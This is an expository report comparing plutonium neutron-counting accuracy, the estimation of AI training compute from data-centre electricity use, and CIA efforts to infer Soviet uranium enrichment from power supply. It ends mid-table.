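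The third rate also takes longer to measure well. The counter must detect all three neutrons to record a triple, so triples are rarer than pairs and their statistical error is larger. For scrap with α = 5 and between 1 and 100 g of plutonium-240, Ensslin and colleagues expect a random error of 2 to 12 per cent after 1,000 seconds, compared with about 0.5 per cent for coincidence counting. For waste with a lot of fluoride, the error can exceed 100 per cent. Coincidence counting is still the better choice when the inspector knows the material is pure.

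### The efficiency has to be known

The three equations contain four quantities: mass, α, M and the detection efficiency ε. The analyst can solve for any three of them but has to know the fourth, according to *Total Measurement Uncertainty in Neutron Coincidence Multiplicity Analysis* (McElroy, 2020), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

An error in the assumed efficiency leads to an error in the calculated mass, as the pure-oxide can shows. Its rates are 34,240 singles, 8,260 doubles and 1,815 triples at an efficiency of 53.3 per cent. If the analyst assumes 56 per cent instead, the equations still have an exact solution, with a mass of 37.3 g, α = 0.54 and M = 1.043, all plausible values for an oxide. The 5 per cent error in the efficiency therefore produces a 7 per cent error in the mass that the analyst cannot detect from the fit.

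Operators measure the efficiency of these counters with a californium-252 source, which emits neutrons at a known rate. The efficiency must stay the same when a can of plutonium replaces the source. Water or other light material in the can slows neutrons before they reach the detector, which changes their chance of producing a pulse. Designers reduce this effect by placing several rings of tubes at different depths in the polyethylene. The ratio between the counts in the inner and outer rings also gives a rough measure of the neutrons' energy, which analysts can use to make a further correction.

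Large waste drums are harder to measure because their contents can change the efficiency from one drum to the next. Analysts may assume that M = 1, which is reasonable for a few grams of thinly spread plutonium, and solve for the efficiency instead. Ensslin and colleagues estimate that this makes the random error three to four times larger, or 5 to 15 per cent at best.

### When the assumptions fail

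The point model assumes that the counter's efficiency and the chance of fission are the same throughout the item. It also assumes that alpha-reaction neutrons have the same energies as fission neutrons, that hardly any neutrons disappear inside the item without causing fission, and that a whole chain of fissions happens at once. McElroy writes that real items rarely meet these conditions.

To show how easily it fails, McElroy simulated a speck of oxide, almost a point, containing one milligram of plutonium at the centre of a counter. The counter was still about 3 per cent more efficient for the fission neutrons than for the alpha-reaction neutrons, which have more energy on average. An analyst who used the item's average efficiency, as is common, would get the mass wrong by about 2 per cent.

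Laboratories deal with such errors by measuring plutonium items of known mass and adjusting the counter's settings until the calculated masses are right. In one case McElroy describes, measurements on known mixed oxide (a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides used as reactor fuel) changed the efficiency setting from 55.6 to 54.3 per cent and the triples gate fraction from 0.3896 to 0.400. These changes were several times larger than the normal uncertainty in those settings. McElroy calls them arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the model justifies them.

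They work for items that closely resemble the standards, but even then the adjustment may not be unique. The three standards in that case all came from the same source material, so only their mass and multiplication differed, and another combination of settings might have fitted them equally well. (The laboratory later tested other types of material.)

Researchers tested the method outside its usual setting in 2019, at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre, SCK CEN. *Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* (2023) describes how they measured mixed-oxide sources behind various shielding materials, with helium-3 detectors built as flat slabs. They used the point model to calculate the masses from the total and pair rates. The results were 15 per cent too low on average. This error was systematic, so counting for longer would not have reduced it.

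They then simulated the whole set-up, including the size of the sources, the multiplication, and the neutrons that scattered off the walls, floor and ceiling. When they used the efficiency from the simulation, the calculated masses were typically a few per cent too high, with some outliers. Further calculations suggested that alpha-reaction neutrons matter when multiplication is not negligible, as the α in the doubles equation implies. The improvement depended on good information about both the room and the sources, and an inspector faced with an unfamiliar object would have that information only for the room.

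Waste crates violate the single-point assumption more obviously, because plutonium in real waste tends to be scattered at random through the container. *Neutron coincidence imaging for active and passive neutron assays* (2001), from Los Alamos, reports that this scattering leads to significant errors in both coincidence and multiplicity counting. It proposes recording which pairs of detectors fired together and using those pairs to reconstruct an image of where the neutrons came from. In simulated data, the pairs gave a considerably better image than the singles alone. The method needs this extra information because no adjustment of the same three rates would show where in the crate the plutonium was.

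A different failure occurs when inspectors measure reactor fuel under water. Slow neutrons then cause many of the fissions, so Böhnel's equations no longer hold, according to the paper that introduces the *generalized multiplication correlation model*. This model replaces the equations and includes both fast and slow multiplication.

Analysts have more accurate tools than the point model. According to Mattingly, detailed simulations that follow individual neutrons can represent uneven items well, but they take minutes to days, whereas the point model takes seconds at most. A simulation also needs a description of the item as input, and that description is what the inspector is trying to check.

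### Error figures that leave out most of the errors

Comparing a declaration with a measurement requires a reliable figure for the total uncertainty, as Favalli, Croft and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification In Neutron Multiplicity Measurements*. If the stated uncertainty is too small, honest operators will seem to have discrepancies to explain.

McElroy and Croft, in a conference paper with the same title as McElroy's report, call the typical analysis "crude, almost cursory". It calculates the scatter in the mass from the random scatter in the singles, doubles and triples rates, but leaves out the uncertainty in the efficiency, the gate fractions and the nuclear constants. Laboratories nevertheless often quote an uncertainty of 1 to 2 per cent for the mass.

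The omitted errors can be as large as that. Ensslin and colleagues put the limit on accuracy at about 2 per cent when a laboratory calibrates its counter only with californium and published nuclear data. McElroy's other sources of error include how full the can is, its position in the cavity, the density of the powder, moisture and impurities. All of these errors can shift the result in the same direction every time an inspector repeats the measurement, so close agreement between repeats does not rule them out.

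Even the statistical uncertainty can be wrong. The three rates come from the same stream of pulses, so their random errors are correlated, and most software assumes that the correlation is perfect. For one measurement, McElroy found an uncertainty of 1.13 g on that assumption, but 1.52 g using the correlation observed in the data.

### The conditions for an accurate measurement

The method works well under good conditions. In *Passive assay of plutonium metal plates using a fast-neutron multiplicity counter*, Di Fulvio, Shin and colleagues measured plates at Idaho National Laboratory with effective masses from 5 to 500 g. Their detectors used organic scintillators, materials that give off a flash of light when a fast neutron hits them. Because the neutrons did not have to slow down first, the time gate could be as short as 40 billionths of a second, which limits chance coincidences. After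 calibration, the system took four minutes to determine the effective mass of an unknown plate above 50 g with an uncertainty of less than 1 per cent.

The plates were easier to measure than a can of scrap. Pure metal has no alpha-reaction neutrons, and the number of coincident neutrons rose steadily with the plates' effective mass. Di Fulvio and colleagues could therefore calibrate the count against plates of known mass and use it to estimate the mass of another plate. They did not have to work out an unknown mixture of mass, impurities and multiplication, because choosing pure metal plates had already ruled out most other explanations for a given count.

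This accuracy is possible partly because physicists can write equations for how plutonium produces neutrons, and the most important constants in those equations are fixed by nature. A gram of plutonium-240 undergoes 473 fissions a second, whatever the operator does. But the operator can alter the isotopic mix, the impurities, the packing and the surroundings, by accident or on purpose. Gamma spectroscopy and the triples rate help the inspector account for some of these, but only if the inspector controls the rest.

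Putting the can in a well counter provides much of that control. The counter surrounds the item at a fixed distance and shields it from most other neutron sources, and the inspector can measure the counter's efficiency beforehand. The Belgian results show how much accuracy can fall when the detectors, the shielding and the room differ from what the equations assume.

The inspector also needs calibration standards, which are plutonium items of known mass that resemble the unknown ones. McElroy stresses that each type of material needs its own calibration, so the inspector must know what type is in the can to measure it accurately. In safeguards, the operator declares the type.

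The inspector can partly check the declaration. If the operator declares pure oxide, the inspector can calculate the mass once with the expected α and once from all three rates. If the two results disagree, that suggests the oxide is not pure. The ratio of neutron counts in the detector's inner and outer rings can also help distinguish metal from oxide. For items that remain unexplained, Ensslin and colleagues recommend calorimetry, which measures the heat from the plutonium's decay and does not depend on neutrons.

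## Does the energy used determine the number of operations?

A data centre's electricity meter measures energy, so a verifier has to know how many operations the site performs per joule to convert a reading into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues propose measuring the power that AI chips draw over time and multiplying it by the chips' energy efficiency. They would infer the efficiency from the chips' running hours, temperature, cooling and wear, and from reference measurements and perhaps magnetic readings.

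Unlike the fission rate of plutonium-240, the number of operations per joule changes when an operator buys different chips, uses a different number format or improves its software. The energy reading therefore limits how much computing a site can have done but does not determine the amount.

### From electricity to operations

The conversion is:

operations = (facility energy ÷ overhead factor) × peak operations per joule × utilisation

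The overhead factor, which the industry calls power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Dividing the facility's total by PUE removes the energy used for cooling and power distribution, but not the energy used by the fans inside the servers, because a meter at the server's plug counts them as part of the computer (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*).

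Peak operations per joule is a server's peak rate divided by its power draw. The formula is the earlier hardware calculation with energy in place of the number of chips and the running time, so a verifier who knows the energy doesn't need to count the chips.

Suppose a site draws 100 MW for 90 days, has an overhead factor of 1.2 and is full of servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) shows where the H100's peak rate comes from. The chip has 132 processing blocks, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle in 16-bit arithmetic, at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. That makes 989 trillion operations a second. For the server's power, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a maximum of about 8.4 kW. The calculation is then:

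- 100 MW for 90 days is 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 216 GWh.
- Dividing by 1.2 leaves 6.5 × 10¹⁴ joules for the computers.
- Eight chips perform up to 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8,400 W, which is 9.4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule.
- Multiplying the last two results gives a ceiling of 6.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Utilisation in language-model training is usually 20 to 60 per cent, which gives a range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

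The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW. A verifier who used that figure would get a ceiling of 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 18 per cent too low, because servers draw less than their rating and the same power can therefore run more of them.

The overhead factor is less of a problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, uses an average of 1.14 for specialised AI sites in 2023 and 1.43 for all US data centres, which would give ceilings of 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 5.1 × 10²⁶ respectively. The factor cannot be less than 1, so a verifier who knows nothing about the cooling can use 1 and get a safe ceiling of 7.3 × 10²⁶.

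### How the chip and the number format move the ceiling

The next table keeps the 100 MW and the 90 days but changes the chip and the number format. The GB300 is a recent Nvidia chip. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, lists its peak as 2,500 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, and its "all-in" power as 2.12 kW per chip. For Rubin, the next generation, Nvidia publishes totals for a 100 MW site with 40,000 chips.

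| Chip | Number format | Ceiling (operations) | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| GB300 | 16-bit | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 6.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |

The GB300 rows assume that the all-in power excludes the site's cooling. If it includes cooling, those figures rise by a fifth. The Rubin rows need no overhead factor if NVIDIA's 100 MW covers the whole site.

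The highest ceiling is 18 times the lowest for the same amount of electricity. When Epoch AI knows a site's power capacity but not its chips, it sometimes estimates performance by assuming the chips the site is most likely to use. That is reasonable for a database, but a verifier who did the same would set the ceiling too low if the operator had more efficient chips than expected.

An inspection or purchase records could establish the chip type. The number format is harder to establish because software sets it and can change it from one job to the next. For chips that run jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format, accepting that this may overestimate the total. Assuming 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic doubles the ceiling on the H100, and assuming 4-bit instead of 16-bit raises it almost ninefold on Rubin. Smaller formats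 could raise it further. Erben and colleagues cite a one-bit design in which a multiplication and an addition together take 0.20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 7.66 in 16-bit arithmetic.

A ceiling is still useful for ruling out small sites. To perform 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold, the H100 site would need at least 35 GWh in 16-bit arithmetic. The Rubin site would need only 2 GWh in 4-bit arithmetic and would use that in about 20 hours. A verifier who did not know which chips a site had could therefore rule it out only if it used less than about 2 GWh, assuming that nobody had a more efficient chip than Rubin. That limit will fall as chips improve. Epoch AI assumes that the performance per watt of future systems will rise by a factor of 1.26 a year, doubling every three years.

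Programs usually run below a chip's published peak rate, which leaves a safety margin. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Their programs reached 247 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with a published peak of 312 trillion. In 8-bit arithmetic they reached 308 trillion, about half the published 624 trillion.

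An operator with spare chips could use up some of that margin by running them more slowly. The energy needed to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, and chips need less voltage at lower speeds. Kimpson and colleagues estimate from general chip physics that the energy per operation varies by a factor of about 1.5 across a modern chip's voltage range. They could not test this because their computing centre did not let them set the clock speed. If the estimate is right, running chips more slowly could raise the ceiling by up to half, though the idle power of the extra chips would reduce the gain.

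### A ceiling without a floor

The energy reading gives no useful lower limit on training compute, because a data centre can use electricity without training anything. It might be serving a model to customers or doing scientific computing, and even idle servers draw power. A server that Latif and colleagues tested at Brookhaven National Laboratory drew 1.86 kW when idle, about a fifth of its maximum power draw.

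The 100 MW site has room for about 9,900 such servers. If they were all idle for 90 days, they would use 40 GWh, not counting cooling. Running at their peak rate, they could perform 10²⁶ operations on 30 GWh. A verifier who looked only at total energy could not tell an idle cluster from one that had briefly run at its peak rate.

Latif and colleagues also ran a stress test, a program that multiplies matrices continuously to load the chips and the main processors as heavily as possible. It performs a huge number of operations but trains no model. The server drew a median of 8.43 kW during the test. It drew 7.92 kW when the team trained a language model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions about images.

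Much of a chip's energy can also go into moving data. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) models an H100 as using 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit transferred from memory. On those figures, fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 360 operations. A program that uses each number many times after fetching it therefore performs far more operations per joule than one that uses each number once.

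Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured how large this effect can be in training. They varied the batch size, which is the number of examples a chip processes before each model update. With 128 examples per batch, average utilisation ranged from 28 to 44 per cent, depending on the chip. With one example, utilisation fell below 1.3 per cent, but the chips still drew about 60 per cent as much power as with 128. The larger batch therefore produced more than ten times as many operations per joule.

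Economic incentives set a rough floor on utilisation for honest companies, since few would pay for a cluster and then run it at 1 per cent of capacity. Baker and colleagues write that one way to model efficiency is to assume that the user wants as many operations per second as possible. This assumption does not indicate how much of the work is training.

### The energy cost of an operation

Kimpson and colleagues write a chip's power draw as:

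power = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used by everything else, such as leakage current and cooling. A meter shows only the total. If r is unknown, many operations that each use little energy can produce the same reading as a few that each use a lot.

The energy per operation on an A100 varied widely across 60 measured combinations of number format, data values and data location. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules, for 8-bit multiplication of zeros, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit arithmetic on values chosen to switch as many transistors as possible. The number format alone typically changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.

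The values being multiplied changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.9. A transistor uses most of its energy when it switches, and multiplying zeros switches few transistors. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) attributes an earlier measurement of the same effect to Bhalachandra and colleagues, who ran one matrix multiplication on an A100 with fixed values and then with random ones. The run with random values drew 67 per cent more power and took about 4 per cent longer, so each operation used roughly 74 per cent more energy.

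Even when the number format is known, the number of operations per unit of energy can vary by a factor of two. In 16-bit arithmetic, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. An A100 that used 1 kWh on such work would have performed between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Real training should fall well inside that range, because models are not trained on data that is all zeros, but an outsider would need measurements of similar training jobs to know where.

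Manufacturing differences matter much less. Three more A100s gave the same limits to within 2 to 3 per cent. A verifier could therefore calibrate on one chip and apply the result to others of the same model, provided they were doing the same kind of work.

A total energy reading gives only one equation, but the overhead factor, the energy per operation and the share of the work that is training are all unknown. The energy per operation itself depends on the chip, the number format, the data and the voltage. In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a neutron counter can measure three rates to solve for three unknowns.

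The energy ceiling is like the upper limit from a neutron count with only two rates, but looser. The neutron limit was about 51 g for a can holding 30 or 40 g. At 40 per cent utilisation, the energy ceiling is two and a half times the actual number of operations, even when the verifier knows the chip and the format.

Another signal might reduce the uncertainty, as the triples rate does for plutonium. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could read the chips' clock speed with a nearby antenna and use it to look up the voltage, though they have not tested this. Knowing the voltage would remove one of the unknowns.

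### Predicting power is easier than predicting operations

Engineers have measured the power that known jobs draw much more thoroughly than they have studied how to infer a job from its power draw. Their measurements show how widely utilisation and efficiency vary between ordinary jobs.

Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on their H100 server, changing only the batch size. Each run went through the same 50,000 small images 200 times, so both runs needed almost the same number of operations.

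| | 512 images per batch | 4,096 images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Median server power | 4.68 kW | 6.26 kW |
| Duration | 26.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Total energy | 123 kWh | 30 kWh |

The run with lower power used four times as much energy because it took five times as long. A verifier who had calibrated on the faster run would have overestimated the operations in the slower one fourfold, while one who had calibrated on the slower run would have estimated about a quarter of the true figure for the faster one. The model was small for such a powerful server, and a company training a large language model would be unlikely to leave so much capacity unused. Even so, the example shows that the chip type and the training task do not determine how much energy a run uses.

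Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven measurements with published data from another operator's H100 clusters. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a server's power from the number of operations it performs, with an average error of 11.4 per cent. Estimates based on the manufacturer's rating were off by 27 to 37 per cent, because even demanding training jobs drew no more than 76 per cent of the rating on average.

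Enskat and Wiesner tested the relationship more widely, with almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip. For each type they fitted a straight line that predicts power from utilisation. The average error was around 10 per cent. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of number format and batch size, the error fell to around 1 per cent, about as small as the random variation between repeated runs.

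Predicting a chip's power accurately does not guarantee an accurate estimate of its utilisation from its power. One of the six chips, Nvidia's L4, has a power limit of 72 W and already draws about 64 W when idle. Enskat and Wiesner predicted its power to within 3.5 per cent, their best result for any chip, because its power hardly changes. But that error is about 2.5 W, roughly a quarter of the range between an idle L4 and a busy one, so its power would reveal very little about its utilisation.

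The chips used for large training runs have a wider range. On the A100, each additional percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 W. If the chip draws 300 W, an 11 per cent error in power is 33 W, or about 7 percentage points of utilisation. A verifier could then estimate a true utilisation of 40 per cent as anything from 33 to 47 per cent. That error would be tolerable for many purposes, but the estimate depends on the verifier already knowing how power relates to utilisation on that chip, and on the chip training a language model.

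Power use and efficiency are no more uniform on newer chips. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared two Nvidia chips from the same generation, the B200 and the B300. In training, the chips drew between 46 and 93 per cent of their rated power, depending on the chip and the model. When running one trained image model, the B200 processed 8.8 images per joule and the B300 processed 2.9. On another model, made up of a few large matrix multiplications, the B300 was 11 per cent more efficient.

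Zand and colleagues could not tell whether the B300's poor results came from delays in starting many small tasks or from immature software for the new chip. If software is the cause, an update could change the number of images per joule on the same hardware and make a verifier's calibration out of date. Large language models consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so they probably vary less than these image models.

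### Estimating operations from power

In 2026 a researcher tried to estimate the number of operations in a training run from measurements of the hardware. The first test used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with a maximum power of 25 W. The researcher ran short language-model training jobs with different settings and kept the 21 that used the chip at least 80 per cent of the time. The researcher then calibrated a linear formula on 14 of these jobs and tested it on the other seven, repeating this for 200 random divisions of the jobs. The average error was 4.5 per cent, but in 59 per cent of the divisions the estimate for at least one test job was off by more than 10 per cent.

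The second test used two Nvidia V100s, which are older data-centre chips, joined by a fast link. Its 88 workload settings varied the model's size and shape, the length of the texts and the batch size. The researcher ran each setting ten times, calibrated on two-thirds of the settings and tested on the rest. The true number of operations came from software that recorded the size of every matrix multiplication.

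| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory activity and traffic between the chips | 15.1% |
| Linear formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals and the job's duration | 10.4% |

The extra signals made the linear formula slightly worse, whereas the triples rate greatly improves a plutonium measurement. Nobody has an equation for memory activity as reliable as the one for triples, and the sensor reported only how often the memory was busy, not how much data it moved.

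The researcher then played an operator trying to make the estimate too low. Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent below the true number of operations. The neural network, which had been the most accurate method when the operator hid nothing, was also the easiest to mislead. The researcher designed both the estimator and the attacks, and did not check whether training under the hostile settings would produce a useful model. An independent team with more time might get better or worse results.

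The experiment behind these results had advantages that a verifier with a meter at the fence would lack. It read sensors built into two old chips, so the readings covered only the chip boards and excluded the main processors, the cooling and every other machine. The researcher calibrated and tested on the same two chips, using the same training program and 16-bit format. Every job was training, and nearly all the jobs kept the chips busy.

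The number of operations also depends on which ones are counted. The software in the V100 experiment counted the operations that the training method requires, whereas a power meter measures the energy used by every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. Developers of large models often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which uses energy but does not add to a count based on the model's size. A verifier and an operator would have to agree on which operations to count before comparing figures.

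### What would settle the question

Laboratories tested neutron counting on plutonium items of known mass. The equivalent for data centres would be a series of blind trials on current clusters with metered power. The operator would run a mixture of jobs, including training in several formats, serving, stress tests and idle periods, while a third party recorded the true number of operations. Analysts would receive the power data and commit to an estimate and an error range before seeing the true number. None of the experiments described here included such a trial.

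The trials would need to use meters outside the machines. Kimpson and colleagues also relied on a sensor built into the chip, and they list using an external meter and moving from one chip to a whole facility as the next things to study. They expect a facility to be harder because the operator can choose how to divide the work among thousands of chips and several number formats.

Repeating the trials with different amounts of information would show which unknown causes most of the error. One group of analysts could receive only the site's total energy, a second could also receive the chip type, and a third could receive all of that plus the number format and recordings of similar jobs. If the third group did well and the first did badly, a meter would be useful mainly alongside inspections or declarations. A separate round with a hostile team would show how much accuracy is lost when the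 operator knows the method.

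## Can a plant's output be read from a distance? The nuclear record

In the late 1950s the CIA tried to estimate how much uranium-235 the Soviet Union was making for nuclear weapons. Its analysts could not enter the plants, so they estimated how much electricity the plants used and tried to infer the amount of uranium from that. This is the closest nuclear precedent for estimating training compute from a data centre's power supply. The electricity estimates were accurate to within about 10 per cent. Calculating kilograms of uranium from them was much harder, and became harder still when the Soviet Union changed the way it enriched uranium.

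### The power supply to the Urals plants

In *The Decryption of a Picture*, the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt recounts that his colleague Charles Reeves showed him a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* in August 1958. It was of the room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers controlled the Urals electricity grid. A large diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and transmission lines. Reeves had worked in a similar control room in Boston and understood what the diagram was for, but the censor had taped over the names and meters.

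The CIA was interested in three sites on that grid: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and a closed complex of unknown purpose near Nizhnyaya Tura. CIA economists were already trying to estimate the sites' consumption by subtracting ordinary demand from the region's total generation. Reeves wanted to trace the power flowing to each site.

At first too many interpretations fitted the photograph. A dot on the diagram could be a generator, a switch or a transformer. The diagram might cover only the Sverdlovsk area or the whole Urals, and the magazine had cropped its edges. Reeves made progress when he recognised a hydroelectric plant near Perm, because the pattern of its transmission lines matched a drawing in a Soviet trade journal. He then followed the lines to neighbouring stations and checked his reading against other evidence. A British delegation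 had visited two power stations in 1957, one with eight generators and one with five, and the diagram had the right number of dots for each.

According to a Soviet book, the first high-voltage line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Photographs from an unmanned balloon later showed that the route bypassed the large town on the way, so the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the two atomic sites. By his own count, Reeves used 103 Soviet publications, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returning prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

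In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant was receiving 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent. He put the supply to the Kyshtym reactors at 150 MW, plus or minus 30 per cent, and to the unknown complex at up to 100 MW. A U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites that July. The photographs showed that his estimate for the enrichment plant was only about 10 per cent too high, and that the unknown complex made and stored nuclear weapons.

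Reeves succeeded partly because physics limits how much power a given set of lines and generators can deliver. He could also test each uncertain reading of the diagram by checking its consequences elsewhere. The U-2 photographs confirmed only his estimate of the power, but the CIA wanted to know about the uranium.

### From megawatts to kilograms

Lowenhaupt wrote that a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it uses. That is true as long as the process stays the same, but an analyst also has to know how much electricity the plant needs for each kilogram it produces.

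The plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more often because they are lighter. Each barrier separates the isotopes only a little, so the gas has to go through thousands of stages, and running the compressors takes a great deal of electricity.

Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and divides it into P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of depleted waste, or tails. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each, the separative work is:

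SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

Natural uranium contains 0.71 per cent uranium-235. To make one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium and leave tails of 0.3 per cent, a plant needs 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 SWU. If it extracts more of the uranium-235 and leaves tails of 0.2 per cent, it needs only 176 kg of natural uranium but 227 SWU. The full conversion is then:

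kilograms per year = electricity per year ÷ (electricity per SWU × SWU per kilogram)

*Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) gives the electricity use of gaseous diffusion as about 2,400 kWh per SWU. A plant drawing 1,000 MW all year uses 8.76 billion kWh, enough for 3.65 million SWU, or about 19 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium with 0.3 per cent tails.

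The real figure was probably much lower. Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011) reconstructs the capacity of the Soviet plants from histories published after the Cold War. It puts the plant's capacity at the end of 1957, around the time of the *Ogonyok* photograph, at 0.9 million SWU a year, enough for 4.7 tonnes. An analyst who knew the electricity supply almost perfectly but had the wrong figure for efficiency would have overestimated the plant's output fourfold.

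The size of that gap is uncertain because Podvig's capacities are estimates too, and some of the 1,000 MW may have gone to other uses on the site. Still, American intelligence agencies recognised the problem. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes their 1965 view that they knew the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants reasonably well but were very uncertain about the plants' efficiency, and so about their production. A better estimate would have required detailed knowledge of the machines, which Bukharin says remote sensors could not provide.

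An analyst estimating the total stockpile also had to know when each plant had started. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes how the CIA located a second enrichment plant, near Tomsk in Siberia. A scientific officer obtained a fur hat from a man who had lived in the city. Laboratories found traces of slightly enriched uranium on it but no sign that the uranium had been in a reactor. This pointed to an enrichment plant. A U-2 photographed the site in August 1957. Its pictures showed four diffusion buildings in operation, a fifth under construction, and a power station with an estimated capacity of 400 MW.

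Lowenhaupt estimated that the Tomsk diffusion plant was about one-sixth the size of the American one at Oak Ridge, which drew about 2,000 MW. One-sixth of that is about 330 MW, which the power station could have supplied. But the photographs could not show when each part of the site had started running. The CIA got many of those dates in 1958 from a defector who had helped build the site.

Despite these gaps, the American estimate of total production was fairly close for a time. A US intelligence document, summarised in an archive under the title *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, put cumulative production at the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961. Interpolating between the capacities and dates in Podvig's history gives about 13 million SWU by then, enough for 60 to 70 tonnes. Either the analysts assumed a much less efficient process than 2,400 kWh per SWU, or some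 of their errors cancelled out. They also projected 285 tonnes by mid-1966, about 50% more than the 180 to 200 tonnes the same interpolation gives.

Podvig estimates that the Soviet plants had performed about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987. About a third of that went into fuel rather than weapons, for use in power stations, ships and research reactors at home and abroad. The plants used electricity in the same way whatever the uranium was for, so no one could have worked out from power readings alone how much of it was for bombs.

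### How centrifuges broke the method

A gas centrifuge separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast, which moves the heavier molecules towards the wall. It does not have to force gas through thousands of barriers, as a diffusion plant does. Bernstein says that a centrifuge plant uses about a tenth as much electricity as a diffusion plant of the same capacity and has about a tenth of the roof area. Modern centrifuges use even less electricity, around 50 kWh per SWU, which is nearly 50 times less than diffusion.

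American specialists understood early on that centrifuge plants would be easy to hide. *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Batch and Von Halle, 1960), a secret Oak Ridge study, described designs for two plants that could each make 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. One used existing centrifuge technology and needed 3 MW of power and half an acre. The other used faster machines, expected within three years, and needed 1 MW and a quarter of an acre. Diesel generators could power either plant, so neither would need a grid connection.

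Their figures imply about 3,000 kWh per SWU for the slower machines and 1,000 for the faster ones. The plant with the slower machines would therefore have used more electricity per SWU than a typical diffusion plant. It would have been hard to detect simply because it was small. One centrifuge separates far more than one diffusion stage, so a small plant can still reach weapons grade.

The faster design came from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union and then at the University of Virginia. Levin and colleagues mention his time in the Soviet project, so some American specialists knew that the Soviet Union had at least studied the technology. When Zippe patented the design in the West, Soviet officials chose not to object because a protest would have revealed that they were still interested, according to a Soviet centrifuge designer quoted by Bukharin.

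Soviet engineers started a pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges in 1957, in an old diffusion building at Verkh Neyvinsk. Bukharin says that the first phase of the full-scale plant was running by 1962 and the whole plant by 1964, whereas Podvig dates the plant's three phases to 1964–66.

In March 1964 the Oak Ridge specialists produced *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), another study of how a country might build a secret centrifuge plant. Four months later, American intelligence agencies concluded that significant Soviet production by centrifuge was unlikely. They reasoned from the size of the Soviet diffusion plants, which they thought left little need for another process. A top-secret document from September 1969 still treated Soviet centrifuge work as speculative, according to the archive summary *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023).

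According to Podvig's figures, by 1971 centrifuges at Verkh Neyvinsk provided 4.9 million SWU a year and the remaining diffusion plant provided 1.3 million. The next table shows what an analyst would have inferred by assuming that the whole site still used diffusion. The 1971 electricity figure is calculated from assumed rates of 2,400 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 240 kWh per SWU for centrifuges.

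| Verkh Neyvinsk | End of 1957 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
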